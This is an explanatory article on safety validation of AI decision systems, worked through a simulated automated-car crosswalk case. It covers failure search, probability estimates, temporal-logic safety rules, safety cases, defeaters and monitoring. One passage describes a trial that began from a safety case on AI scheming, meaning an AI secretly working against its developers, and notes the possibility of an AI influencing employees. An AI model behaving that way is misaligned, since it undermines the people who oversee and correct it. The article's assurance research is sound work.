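# Interpretable and Transparent Safety Validation of AI Decision Systems

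## What a safety validation result is and what makes it checkable

Safety validation means testing whether a system behaves safely in the environment where people will use it. For AI systems that make decisions, such as driving software, clinical advisers and language-model agents that act through software tools, much of the testing happens in simulation, where a crash hurts nobody and testers can replay the same few seconds as often as needed. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes validation from verification, which means proving that a system meets its written requirements. A car may meet all its requirements and still do something dangerous in a situation they don't cover.

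A safety validation result is a statement about a system's safety, together with the evidence for it. Most people who rely on that statement did not run the tests, so they can use it well only if they understand it, can see what it is based on, and have some way to check it.

### The crosswalk case

Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, simulate an automated car approaching a crosswalk as a pedestrian steps out. The car starts 35 m from the crosswalk, travelling at 11.7 m/s (about 42 km/h). The pedestrian starts 4 m from the centre of the lane and walks towards it at 1.5 m/s. If neither changes speed, the pedestrian reaches the centre of the lane after 2.7 seconds and the car reaches the crosswalk after 3.0. The car should stop safely before the crosswalk, but it has little room to spare, because braking at the software's "comfortable"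 rate of 2 m/s² takes about 34 m.

The system under test is the decision system the testers are validating, along with any tools and safeguards they count as part of it. Here it is a modified version of the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for holding a target speed while keeping a distance from whatever is ahead. The choice of what to include matters because, if the real car also had a separate emergency brake, a collision rate measured without it would describe a different system from the one on the road.

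The operating domain is the range of conditions in which someone claims the system is safe. A developer might claim the system is safe at marked crosswalks, on dry streets, below 50 km/h, with one pedestrian at a time. A collision in heavy snow would not refute that claim, though it might make people ask why the claim was so narrow.

A disturbance is anything in the environment that varies and can affect the system. Corso and Kochenderfer use six: the pedestrian's acceleration and the car's errors in sensing the pedestrian's position and velocity, each in two directions. The simulator draws new values every 0.2 seconds. Their disturbance model, which assigns probabilities to those values, makes large accelerations less likely than small ones and prevents the pedestrian from changing acceleration too abruptly.

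A failure is any breach of the safety rule, a precise statement of what must always or never happen. In this case a failure is a collision. (Testers often write such rules in a formal language, signal temporal logic, so that a computer can check them.)

The crosswalk case is small and includes no measurements of a real car. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019), which first used it, sized the road to California regulations but left a more realistic pedestrian for future work. Such a pedestrian's movement could depend on where the car is and whether the pedestrian is paying attention.

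### Three validation tasks

Corso and colleagues divide the field into three tasks. Here $\mathbf{x}$ is a whole sequence of disturbances, $f(\mathbf{x})$ is what then happens in the simulator, $\psi$ is the safety rule, and $p(\mathbf{x})$ is the probability of that sequence under the disturbance model.

Falsification is the search for any failure at all:

$$\text{find } \mathbf{x} \text{ such that } f(\mathbf{x}) \text{ breaks } \psi.$$

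Random guessing is slow when failures are rare, so the search usually follows a score that falls as danger rises. For the crosswalk, the score could be the closest distance between car and pedestrian. The search tries a sequence, measures this distance, and looks for a change that shrinks it. The collision it finds may be too unlikely to matter much, because it requires a pedestrian to lurch back and forth while every sensor errs in the worst direction.

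Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the failure that the disturbance model rates as most probable:

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{x}} \; p(\mathbf{x}) \text{ such that } f(\mathbf{x}) \text{ breaks } \psi.$$

This is closer to Corso and Kochenderfer's task. Under one of their two settings, the car hits a pedestrian who just keeps walking. The pedestrian's acceleration stays below 0.03 m/s² throughout, which changes the walking speed by less than 0.1 m/s over three seconds.

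Estimating the probability of failure asks how often failures of any kind occur:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x} \sim p}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \text{ breaks } \psi\}\big],$$

that is, the share of crossings that end in a collision when disturbances occur as often as the model assumes. Corso and colleagues single this number out as important for acceptance and certification.

Finding the most likely failure and estimating the failure probability both require a disturbance model, while falsification does not. If the model is wrong about pedestrian behavior, both results will be wrong for real streets, however carefully the testers computed them.

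### Why finding no failure does not prove safety

Suppose a search of the crosswalk case runs all night and finds no collision. The tester has treated the car as a black box, feeding in disturbances and watching what happens without reasoning about its internals. Dijkstra (1970) argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* that such testing can reveal bugs but can never show that none remain. His example was a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years, so testers can sample only a negligible fraction and may miss whole classes of critical inputs. He concluded that a convincing demonstration of correctness has to use knowledge of the mechanism's internal structure.

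The crosswalk is harder to test exhaustively than the multiplier. Three seconds at 0.2 seconds a step makes fifteen steps, and six disturbances at each step make ninety numbers. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be about 10²⁷ sequences, and a billion simulations a second would need some 39 billion years to cover them. Random sampling can also easily miss rare failures. If one crossing in a million ends in a collision, a thousand random runs will find no collisions 99.9% of the time.

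A guided search does better, but whether it finds a failure then depends partly on how good the search method is. In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) had a language model propose test inputs, giving it the signal names and the outcome of each earlier attempt. The model needed fewer simulations on average than existing tools on 14 of 21 benchmark specifications, and on six it typically found a failure on the first attempt. With few simulations allowed, a weaker tool could have found no failures in some of the same systems.

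Corso and colleagues describe several conditions under which testers can stop. These include being confident that the failure probability lies below a threshold, having samples that fill the space of possible disturbances evenly enough, and having visited enough of the situations the simulation could reach. Many imaginable situations are unreachable, so a score based on the share of situations visited may never get near 100%. One remedy is to stop when further samples no longer raise the score, but a flat score may mean either that the search has covered everything it can reach or that it is stuck. An introduction to these methods from the Stanford AI Lab lists as an open question how sure anyone can be that a system is safe when testing has found no failures.

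Formal verification represents the system as a mathematical model and reasons over every possible execution, so it can find a failure if one exists and prove that there are none otherwise. Corso and colleagues note that analysts can verify properties of small neural networks from their weights, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, find the same problem in driving, where the number of scenarios grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary. They add that existing proof methods tend to be too conservative to certify much that is in fact safe. They knew of no automated vehicle that had been shown to be crash-free in real-world driving.

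They also find simulation alone inadequate, because the simulated car and street differ from the real ones and the results can understate the risk. As a middle course, they propose proving that the probability of failure is below a stated threshold, such as the 10⁻⁹ per flight hour they cite for aircraft, and then continuing to lower it. Such a proof tolerates some failures, so it is easier to reach than a proof that none can occur. It still needs a believable account of how often each scenario arises, because a theorem that assumes pedestrians never run does not cover one who does.

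### Interpretable, structural and transparent results

A validation result is interpretable when its intended readers understand it correctly. Corso and Kochenderfer ask that a human be able to understand the results readily, but this is not quite enough, because people can find a sentence easy to understand and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. For example, some readers of "The most likely collision involves a pedestrian who keeps walking" will conclude that a collision is likely, although the sentence doesn't give the probability of a collision.

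A result is structural when it shows which conditions, components and assumptions the safety claim depends on, rather than only giving a score. Corso and Kochenderfer tested the crosswalk scenario under two disturbance models. With fairly accurate sensors, the collision they found came from the pedestrian's movement alone. With noisier sensors, it also involved an error of 0.26 m/s in the pedestrian's measured speed. Comparing the two runs shows that the failure found depends on how accurate the testers assume the sensors to be.

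A report is transparent when it discloses enough about methods, assumptions and failures for others to check its claims. For the crosswalk, this includes at least the driving software's settings, the disturbance model and the search method. Corso and Kochenderfer publish all of these, including the number of candidate descriptions in each round of the search.

A result can easily have one of these properties without the others. If a company announces only that its car hits pedestrians who keep walking at a steady pace, anyone can understand the claim, but they can't tell whether the car braked too late or misjudged the pedestrian's position, and nobody outside the company can test it. If the company instead publishes its simulator, its software and the logs of 100,000 runs, an outsider could eventually check everything, but the logs contain nine million disturbance values, and no reader will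 learn from them how the car fails. The company may also keep an internal analysis that traces every collision to late braking, sensor error or the assumed walking speed. That analysis is structural, but a regulator can't use it if it is written in a notation that only its builders can read.

Only some of this vocabulary is standard, and "structural" in particular has no settled definition. In software engineering, structural testing measures how much of a program's internal control flow and data flow the tests have exercised. Researchers have adapted this idea to neural networks by counting which neurons a test set activates. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) reports that many of these measures are insensitive to how well a test suite detects defects. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) gives reason to doubt that better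 measures would help, because a test set may activate most neurons simply by sharing the biases of the training data. The word has another meaning in work that assesses AI evaluations. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats an evaluation as structurally valid if it captures the structure of the property it sets out to measure, such as a model's awareness of its own situation. None of these meanings requires a result to show what a safety claim depends on.

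*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) defines "interpretable safety validation" narrowly, applying the phrase to algorithms that use an interpretable method to generate hostile behaviour by other road users to validate an automated vehicle. Five of the works it reviews fall into this category, including Corso and Kochenderfer's. The definition covers only driving, and it requires the method that generates the tests to be interpretable but does not require anyone to understand the outcome. Read strictly, it would also exclude half of the second crosswalk failure, since a sensor error is not the behaviour of a road user.

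### Explaining a decision and explaining a result

Most research on explainable AI tries to explain why a model produced a particular output. For a car that brakes at the crosswalk, the explanation might be a heat map of the camera image in which the pixels around the pedestrian are marked as having influenced the decision most. Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that such explanations can be plausible without being faithful, meaning that they match intuition but misrepresent what the model computed. A validation result instead describes the conditions under which the car fails and how often it fails.

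How easy a system is to understand does not determine how easy its validation result is to understand. The car in the crosswalk case runs a short formula with four main settings, so its individual decisions need little explaining. But its failures emerged as sequences of ninety numbers, and Corso and Kochenderfer had to build a method to make them readable. A car driven by a large, opaque neural network could still have a clear validation result, because testers can state the conditions under which it hits people without knowing why it does. People disagree about whether that is good enough or whether someone must also understand the model.

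### Who has to read the result

IEEE 7001-2021, the standard on transparency of autonomous systems, is based on the observation that different people need transparency for different reasons. It sets five levels of transparency, from minimally acceptable to stringent, for each of five groups: users, certifiers, accident investigators, expert advisers in legal proceedings and the wider public (IEEE, *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*). *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), which describes the draft standard, presents transparency as measurable and testable. The standard mainly covers the system itself and what it is doing, but for a validation result it is more useful to start from what each reader has to decide.

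To decide what to change, the engineer at the car's developer needs to know which conditions produce collisions and which component is responsible. A collision rate of 0.01% of runs does not help with that decision, and neither does a single bizarre crash.

A regulator deciding whether to allow the car on public streets, and with what limits, needs to know its operating domain, its estimated failure probability, and which assumptions would change that estimate if they were false. If the car is safe only while its sensors are accurate to 20 cm, the permit might require regular sensor checks.

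An external reviewer, a person or body outside the developer that checks its safety claims, has the narrower job of deciding whether the evidence supports those claims. The reviewer may need to rerun the search with a different pedestrian model or a stronger search tool, and so depends on transparency more than anyone else.

The people who will use the crosswalk never agreed to take part in the test. They have to decide whether to step out in front of such a car and whether to support or oppose allowing it on their street. They are unlikely to read a formula or a confidence interval, but they could use a sentence saying that the car may fail to stop for someone who steps out 35 m ahead and keeps walking. The developer's engineers would need more than that sentence to repair the car.

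## State the claim, its assumptions and the argument

A claim is testable when some possible result would show it to be false. "Our automated car is safe around pedestrians" isn't testable, because the company could respond to any collision by saying it meant a different street, speed or software version.

Mistakes at this step have led to deaths even in industries that test thoroughly. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe how engineers build critical systems such as flight controls. The engineers describe the environment, list the hazards, and eventually check that the finished product meets its safety requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby report that accidents of modern aircraft have come from safety requirements that did not cover the hazards, and none from a failure in the final check. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose developers did not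 deal with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor feeding MCAS, an automatic flight-control function.

### Scoping the claim

Stating a claim starts with the decision it will support. A city's decision to let a company run 20 automated cars on one route for six months, for example, needs less evidence than approving the car for general sale. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a similar approach in aviation. Regulators initially need confidence in the first few months and the first few aircraft, rather than in decades of service. Flights without failure then help to support a longer period and a larger fleet.

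The next step is to define the system boundary. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that complex systems often fail because the boundary includes only the equipment, or in AI only the algorithm, and leaves out the people and services that make it work. The US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular aircraft. For the crosswalk car, the boundary should include the sensors and brakes as well as the driving software, and also the update process if the company can send new software to the cars overnight.

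The operating domain has to match what the car can physically do. With a speed limit of 50 km/h, a car braking at a "comfortable" 2 m/s² may need 48 m to stop, so it can't stop in time if a pedestrian steps out 35 m ahead. With a limit of 42 km/h, it needs at most 34 m. The domain should also consist of conditions that the car or its operator can detect. A company can keep its cars off the road in rain, but it can't enforce a domain that includes only attentive pedestrians.

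The claim also needs to define the harm. "Collision with a pedestrian" is clear, but it doesn't cover the driver behind, who may hit the car if it brakes hard. The company can leave that risk out of this claim as long as another claim covers it.

The claim also needs a threshold. US aviation guidance treats a catastrophic failure as acceptably unlikely only if nobody expects one during the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes, which leads to the familiar limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. The city can reason in the same way. If each car meets 50 people a day who step out in front of it, the 20 cars will have 180,000 such encounters in six months. If the city will accept at most a one-in-ten chance of any collision in that time, the probability per encounter has to be below about one in 1.8 million,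 which it might round to one in two million. The city and the people who use the crosswalks have to decide whether one in ten is tolerable, because no test can settle that.

Finally, the claim needs an end date. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives evidence a validity period and calls for a review when the period ends or when something the evidence depends on changes, whichever comes first. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends a similar rule for audits of leading AI companies, and notes that auditors still have to agree on which changes are big enough to matter. New driving software clearly matters, and new tyres might, since the stopping distance depends on them.

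With all of this settled, the company can replace its vague claim with this one:

> Each time one adult steps onto a marked crosswalk at least 35 m ahead of one of the 20 cars running software version 4.2 on Route A, the probability that the car hits the pedestrian is below one in two million. This claim applies in daylight, on a dry street, with the car travelling at 42 km/h or less. It expires on 30 June 2027 or when the software, sensors, brakes, tyres or route change, whichever comes first.

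The company can no longer explain away a collision on a dry afternoon. Readers can see what the claim leaves out, including children, rain and anyone who steps out 20 m ahead of a car. The city can ask for evidence about those cases or keep the cars off the route when schools let out.

### Listing the assumptions

Even a precise claim takes things for granted, and its authors may not notice all of them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, borrow the philosopher Slavoj Žižek's phrase "unknown knowns" for presuppositions that people hold without being aware of them. Writing assumptions down in a fixed format helps, because an empty cell is easier to spot than a missing thought. For each assumption, the list should give the evidence, what fails if the assumption is false, and how anyone would find out. For the crosswalk car, five rows might look like this:

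| Assumption | Evidence | What fails if it is false | How someone would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensors place the pedestrian to within 20 cm | Track tests with a dummy at measured positions, using the sensors now in the cars | The car may judge the lane clear and brake late | Two sensors disagree by more than 20 cm; a daily check against a fixed target at the depot |
| The road allows braking at 4 m/s² or more | Brake tests on the route in dry weather | On ice that allows only 1 m/s², stopping from 42 km/h takes 68 m | The car slows less than its brakes should make it slow |
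| Pedestrians change pace as the disturbance model assumes | None yet from real streets | The estimated collision probability is wrong, possibly by a lot | A monthly comparison of the model with video from the route |
| The cars run the software that the testers tested | A digital fingerprint of the tested file | The test results describe a different system | Each car compares fingerprints at start-up |
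| The car detects rain, darkness and a second pedestrian | Labelled recordings from the route | The car keeps driving where the claim does not apply | Staff check a sample of trips against weather records and video |

The pedestrian row is the weakest because it has no evidence from real streets and a month could pass before anyone noticed a problem. An official who reads only this table would know what to ask the company for first.

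The last column needs more detail before anyone can act on it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends recording, for each monitored assumption, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold that counts as a violation, the required response and its deadline, and who is responsible for resolving the violation. The deadline matters because, at 42 km/h, comfortable braking leaves the car less than a metre to spare, and the car travels 2.3 m in 0.2 seconds. If a sensor alarm takes 0.2 seconds to act, the car must brake harder.

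Monitors can also fail, for example because a threshold is wrong or staff receive so many alerts that they stop reading them. Some failures are gradual. If the cars' emergency braking activates a little more often each week, no single event breaks an assumption, but the safety margin may be shrinking.

### Claims, argument and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It shows how the evidence supports the claim, which a list of assumptions does not. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the United Kingdom and describes a safety case as a document that developers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system. In the claims-argument-evidence form, a claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is an observation or test result, and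 the argument explains why the evidence or the smaller claims establish the larger claim.

A small argument for the crosswalk car could run as follows:

- Top claim: the collision probability is below one in two million per encounter, under the conditions stated above.
- Subclaim A: the software completed six million random simulated crossings in a row without a collision. Evidence: the run logs.
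- Subclaim B: the testers ran the test correctly. The collision checker detects every collision, the crossings follow the disturbance model, and the tested software is the software in the cars. Evidence: tests of the checker, a review of the sampling code, and the digital fingerprints.
- Subclaim C: the simulator and the disturbance model match the route closely enough. Evidence: the sensor tests, the brake tests and video of pedestrians on the route.
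- Side-claim: nothing else could make the cars more dangerous than the test suggests. Evidence: a hazard analysis of the route.

The argument from subclaim A to the top claim is statistical. A car that collided on average once in every two million crossings would complete six million without a collision only about 5% of the time.

The words "in a row" matter because almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures are ignored. In a similar example in *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), an analyst first writes that the system "passed N tests", then for this reason changes the claim to N successive successes with no other failures.

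Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's stricter version of the safety case. In ordinary practice, subclaims often only suggest that the parent claim is true. Bloomfield and Rushby want the subclaims to guarantee it, so they add the side-claim. Without it, subclaims A to C could all be true while the cars hit people for some reason nobody had considered. If the developers can't yet support a side-claim, they can insert one that amounts to "something missing here" and leave it without evidence, so that the gap stays visible.

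Assurance 2.0 also separates what a test measured from what someone wants to conclude. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with an example from the Second World War. Analysts counted 1.73 bullet holes per square foot on the fuselages of returning bombers and 1.11 on the engines, which seemed to show that the fuselage needed more armour. The statistician Abraham Wald instead advised armouring the areas with the fewest holes, because bombers with heavy engine damage had not returned.

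Evidence can also fit a claim without supporting it much, because it would fit the opposite claim nearly as well. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares two probabilities: $p_1$, the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and $p_0$, the chance of seeing it if the claim is false:

$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1 + p_0}$$

The result is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose the company offers 1,000 random crossings without a collision. A car that just meets the threshold would achieve this 99.95% of the time. A car that hits someone once in 10,000 crossings would achieve it about 90% of the time, so the result is 0.05. Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually recommend calculating such numbers. They think it is usually enough to ask how surprising the evidence would be if the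 claim were false.

### Defeaters and residual doubt

A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine a step in a safety case. Some defeaters, which philosophers call undercutting defeaters, weaken the support for a claim without showing that it is false. For example, the testers may have checked the collision checker only on last year's version of the simulator. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false.

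Corso and Kochenderfer report a collision between the crosswalk car and a pedestrian who walks steadily, which is already a rebutting defeater for the company's figure of one in two million. Most people who step onto a crosswalk do keep walking, so the company can't defend that figure without answering this evidence.

Assurance 2.0 allows three responses to a defeater. The company can refute it, perhaps by showing on a test track that the real car stops in time and that the collision came from a simplification in the simulator. It then keeps the refutation in the case, since a later reviewer will probably have the same doubt. If the defeater holds up, the company has to change the argument or the car. It could slow its cars to 30 km/h near crosswalks, which cuts the comfortable stopping distance from 34 m to 17 m. *R-BED* treats every such change as a new claim that needs its own evidence,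 so the six million crossings would have to be run again at the new speed. Third, the company can accept the defeater as a residual doubt, meaning one that the developers have examined and decided to tolerate, but that would be hard to justify here.

Until someone resolves the defeater, the claim it attacks counts as "unsupported", and so does every claim above it. Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually mark the attacked claim as false, because a good objection to an argument does not prove that its conclusion is wrong. The cars might be safe for a reason the company has not yet given, but the city should not grant a permit based on an unsupported claim.

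Some residual doubt always remains. Engineers may design a system to survive two faults, with good evidence that two is enough, and still meet a third. Bloomfield and Rushby bound the probability that a claim $C$ is false by adding up three sources of doubt:

$$P(\neg C) \le P(\text{deductiveness doubts}) + P(\text{evidential doubts}) + P(\text{interior doubts})$$

Deductiveness doubts concern gaps in the reasoning, such as a hazard missing from the crosswalk list. Evidential doubts concern the tests and measurements. Interior doubts concern a reasoning step that is logically valid but may not apply in this setting. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds contextual doubt, which arises from changes outside the developer's control, such as a new school on Route A. The remedy is to keep monitoring after deployment.

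Small doubts can add up. For example, if human reviewers must judge whether ambiguous simulator alarms were real collisions, ten such judgements may be acceptable but a hundred may not. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore have developers sort residual doubts by severity and count the minor ones. They consider a case finished when it is "indefeasible", meaning the developers have dealt with every doubt they found and are confident that no credible new information would change the decision.

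### Putting a number on confidence

Combining the confidence in each claim into a single number can mislead. Suppose the three subclaims and the side-claim about the crosswalk each have 95% confidence. Multiplying gives 81% for the top claim. If the company deletes subclaim C and all its evidence about real streets, the calculated confidence rises to 86%, although the argument has become much worse.

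Bloomfield and Rushby once proposed this calculation, along with a more cautious one that adds up the doubts. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they no longer recommend either for general use, because both ignore the structure of the argument and always give very low confidence in the top claim. Their new method takes into account why each subclaim is there. For instance, two different checks of the same hazard can make the parent claim more credible than either check alone. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposals by other researchers for calculating confidence and got implausible results from all of them by altering the proposers' own examples.

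Bloomfield and Rushby still see a use for numbers, provided that logical checks and the search for defeaters come first. Officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather. A city official could reasonably ask for both a number and the list of open defeaters, and give more weight to the list.

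### Confirmation bias and paperwork

Safety cases have well-known critics. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. The people responsible had assumed that the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, and the work had become a box-ticking exercise. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued more generally in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people whose task is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and discount evidence that it isn't. She would rather have them try to show that the system is unsafe.

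Bloomfield and Rushby agree that confirmation bias is a natural concern. Outside reviewers help, but they usually arrive late and only from time to time, so in Assurance 2.0 developers look for defeaters at every step and record what they find. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest having a separate team write a counter-case, an argument that the claim is false. That team has the easier task because one strong defeater is enough, and for the crosswalk car, the collision with the steady walker might be that defeater.

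This reply answers much of Leveson's objection, but a team can also fill in defeaters as paperwork. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal to measure confidence by how many of the recorded defeaters the developers have resolved. A team could improve that score by inventing easy defeaters. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and proposes a template in which developers record the reason for each defeater, the assumptions behind it and how severe it is. The reason matters most when developers dismiss a defeater, because it lets a reviewer check their thinking.

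A template can't motivate a company to look for defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby concede, in discussing the 737 MAX, that methods like theirs can't work without a genuine safety culture, and they describe Boeing as ignoring established requirements while the regulator's oversight was weak. They also say that the practical handling of defeaters still needs evaluation. But outsiders can check a company's list of defeaters. If the list omits a pedestrian who keeps walking, a reviewer who knows the published work will conclude that nobody looked very hard.

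### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

A safety case can be sound and still fail if the person who signs off on it does not understand it. That risk grows as companies use AI to write safety cases, because a fluent case is no longer evidence that anyone thought it through. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) proposes that assessors also examine the decision-maker's understanding.

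The method uses two documents. The Understanding Basis extends the safety case by explaining why the available understanding is good enough for the decision. It covers, among other things, which simplifications are "true enough" and where the case disagrees with outside knowledge. Whoever writes it also looks for "pathological coherence", where a case is coherent only because someone left out awkward facts or narrowed the system boundary. In the Personal Understanding Statement, the decision-maker claims an adequate understanding of the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision, and why the decision takes this form and not another.

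For each of these, the decision-maker has to show that they can reason through it, explain it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it, and say how it would need revising. A city official might have to predict, without help, what would happen to the crosswalk claim if the sensors became half as accurate. Officials can't master every detail, so they may rely on an expert's understanding if they say so and give reasons for trusting the expert. They also list what they don't understand and say whether the decision depends on it. An official can probably still decide without knowing how the random number generator works, but should wait if they don't know that the pedestrian model has no evidence from real streets.

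A team of four tried the method for 12 weeks on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. Team members played both the expert and the decision-maker. They began with Google DeepMind's published safety case on scheming, which covers harm from an AI that secretly works against its developers. That case, however, applied to use inside Google and to harm far above the robotics company's limit of $10 million. As they found more defeaters, they widened the system boundary to include the company's software development process, and they changed the decision from deploying the agent to investing in further controls and evidence. By comparing the case with guidance on human insider threats, they also found that the case had left out the possibility that an AI might influence employees.

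The trial suggests that the method can improve a claim while people are still writing it. It does not show that the method can detect a decision-maker who misunderstands the claim, because the team devised tests of understanding but nobody took them. The setting was also fictional, and one of the researchers had created the method. A stronger trial would test whether real officials sign off on a case with a planted flaw.

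### Keeping the case current

A case that a decision-maker understood on the day of signing may be outdated a month later. *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development* (2026) sets the goal of automatically identifying, for every change to software or its environment, which claims, assumptions and tests are affected and what evidence remains usable. If the crosswalk company replaced a sensor, subclaim C would immediately lose its support, but the tests of the collision checker would remain valid.

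Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (AAAI 2026) describes a prototype of part of this. Each safety claim becomes a small machine-readable record containing the property, a description, the metric, the measured value, the evidence and the conditions under which the claim holds. The evidence includes a digital fingerprint of the exact model or dataset used in testing, so results for one version can't be applied to another unnoticed. When developers combine components, rules calculate a record for the combination. For two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, one cautious rule gives the pair 0.6. Before release, software compares the records with a policy and blocks any version that falls short. In a case study on a system that looks up documents before answering, the prototype enforced its policy automatically.

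This makes it much harder to release an untested version by mistake, but the rules for combining scores are only as reliable as the theory behind them. Zhao's own premise is that risks often arise from interactions between components, yet taking the lower of two components' scores would miss a failure that appears only when they work together.

Further evidence collected during operation is harder to use. According to *CUBICS* (2026), monitors usually report only whether a system has violated a constraint, not how much the probability of failure has changed. It may also be uncertain which conditions apply, for instance whether a street counts as wet. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists practical obstacles to safety cases that update themselves, including too much incoming data, the difficulty of revising an argument automatically, and the lack of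 common standards.

An automatic check could reliably catch a mismatch in the software version, which is one of the five assumptions about the crosswalk car. It would catch a wrong pedestrian model only if someone had already arranged to record how people on Route A walk and decided how large a difference from the model would require taking the cars off the road.

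## Write a safety rule that readers understand correctly

To count failures in six million simulated crossings, the crosswalk company must define a failure precisely enough for a computer to recognise. It could count only contact with the pedestrian, but it would learn more from each batch of runs if it also counted near misses, because they happen more often. Suppose it chooses the rule "always keep at least 2 m from the pedestrian", which a city official could remember.

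### The rule as a formula

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for rules about how measured quantities change over time. The smallest STL rule compares a quantity with a number. If $d$ is the distance in metres between car and pedestrian, $d \ge 2$ is true at some moments and false at others. Larger rules add operators for time. $G$ means "always", $F$ means "eventually" (at one moment or more), and $U$ means "until". A subscript gives the time window, here in seconds, so the crosswalk rule for a three-second run is:

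$$G_{[0,3]}(d \ge 2)$$

A computer can check this rule on any run, and it can also calculate the robustness, the margin by which the run satisfies or breaks the rule. Suppose the distances at 0, 1, 2 and 3 seconds are 9, 5, 2.6 and 3.1 m. Subtracting the required 2 m leaves 7, 3, 0.6 and 1.1. "Always" is only as safe as its worst moment, so the robustness is the smallest of these:

$$\rho = \min(7,\ 3,\ 0.6,\ 1.1) = 0.6 \text{ m}$$

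If a rule requires a distance of at least 2 m, a run with a closest distance of 1.5 m would have a margin of −0.5 m, and the negative sign means the run broke the rule. Search tools can look for failures by minimizing this margin. Testers can also search for a Signal Temporal Logic (STL) formula that describes the failures they have already found.

For "eventually", the robustness is the largest margin instead of the smallest. If someone types $F$ in place of $G$, the same run scores 7 m. A run that starts at 9 m and ends in a collision would also score 7 m, because the car was far enough away at one moment.

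The margin depends on how often the simulator takes a reading. Even with a reading every 0.2 seconds, the car travels 2.3 m between readings, so it could come closer than 2 m without any reading violating the rule.

Even a correctly typed rule may not match what its authors want. If the car has stopped and the pedestrian walks past 1 m from the bumper, the car has broken the rule by behaving well. The company could instead require the car to be stationary, or nearly so, whenever the pedestrian is within 2 m. With $v$ for the car's speed in metres per second, that is:

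$$G_{[0,3]}(d < 2 \rightarrow v \le 0.1)$$

The margin at each moment is now the larger of $d - 2$ and $0.1 - v$, which compares metres with metres per second. A car that passes 1 m from the pedestrian scores −1 whether it is doing 5 m/s or 10 m/s. The sign of the margin is still reliable, but its size no longer reflects how dangerous the run was.

### Scoring a black-box robot

*ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for regulators who must judge a system without seeing inside it. The regulator writes STL rules, records many runs, and calculates the robustness margin of every run under every rule. Each rule then gets three scores: the average margin over all runs, the worst margin, and the average margin over the failing runs alone, which measures severity. The regulator can weight the rules by importance and then tell the developer what to improve. For example, if the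 worst margin is far below the average for failing runs, the regulator asks for a study of rare, severe cases.

The team tried this on software that plays the racing game Mario Kart and on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They scored each system, changed its training rewards, retrained it and scored it again.

| Rule | Runs that satisfied it, before and after | Worst margin, before and after |
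|---|---|---|
| Game: stay below 90 km/h | 30% → 83% | −12 → −10 |
| Game: after leaving the track, return within 60 steps | 8% → 99% | −19 → −19 |
| Game: in a sharp turn, don't accelerate until the turn levels out | 87% → 95% | −2.14 → −2.14 |
| Robot: don't keep turning sharply | 9% → 36% | −0.03 → −0.03 |
| Robot: reach the goal within 800 steps | 18% → 54% | −1.66 → −0.88 |
| Robot: move away from an obstacle within 50 steps | 45% → 67% | −0.23 → −0.22 |

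The share of runs satisfying each rule rose by 39.5 percentage points on average. The paper's headline figure is 43.8 points, which is correct only if the rise from 9% to 36% is counted as 53 points, as in one of its captions, instead of 27.

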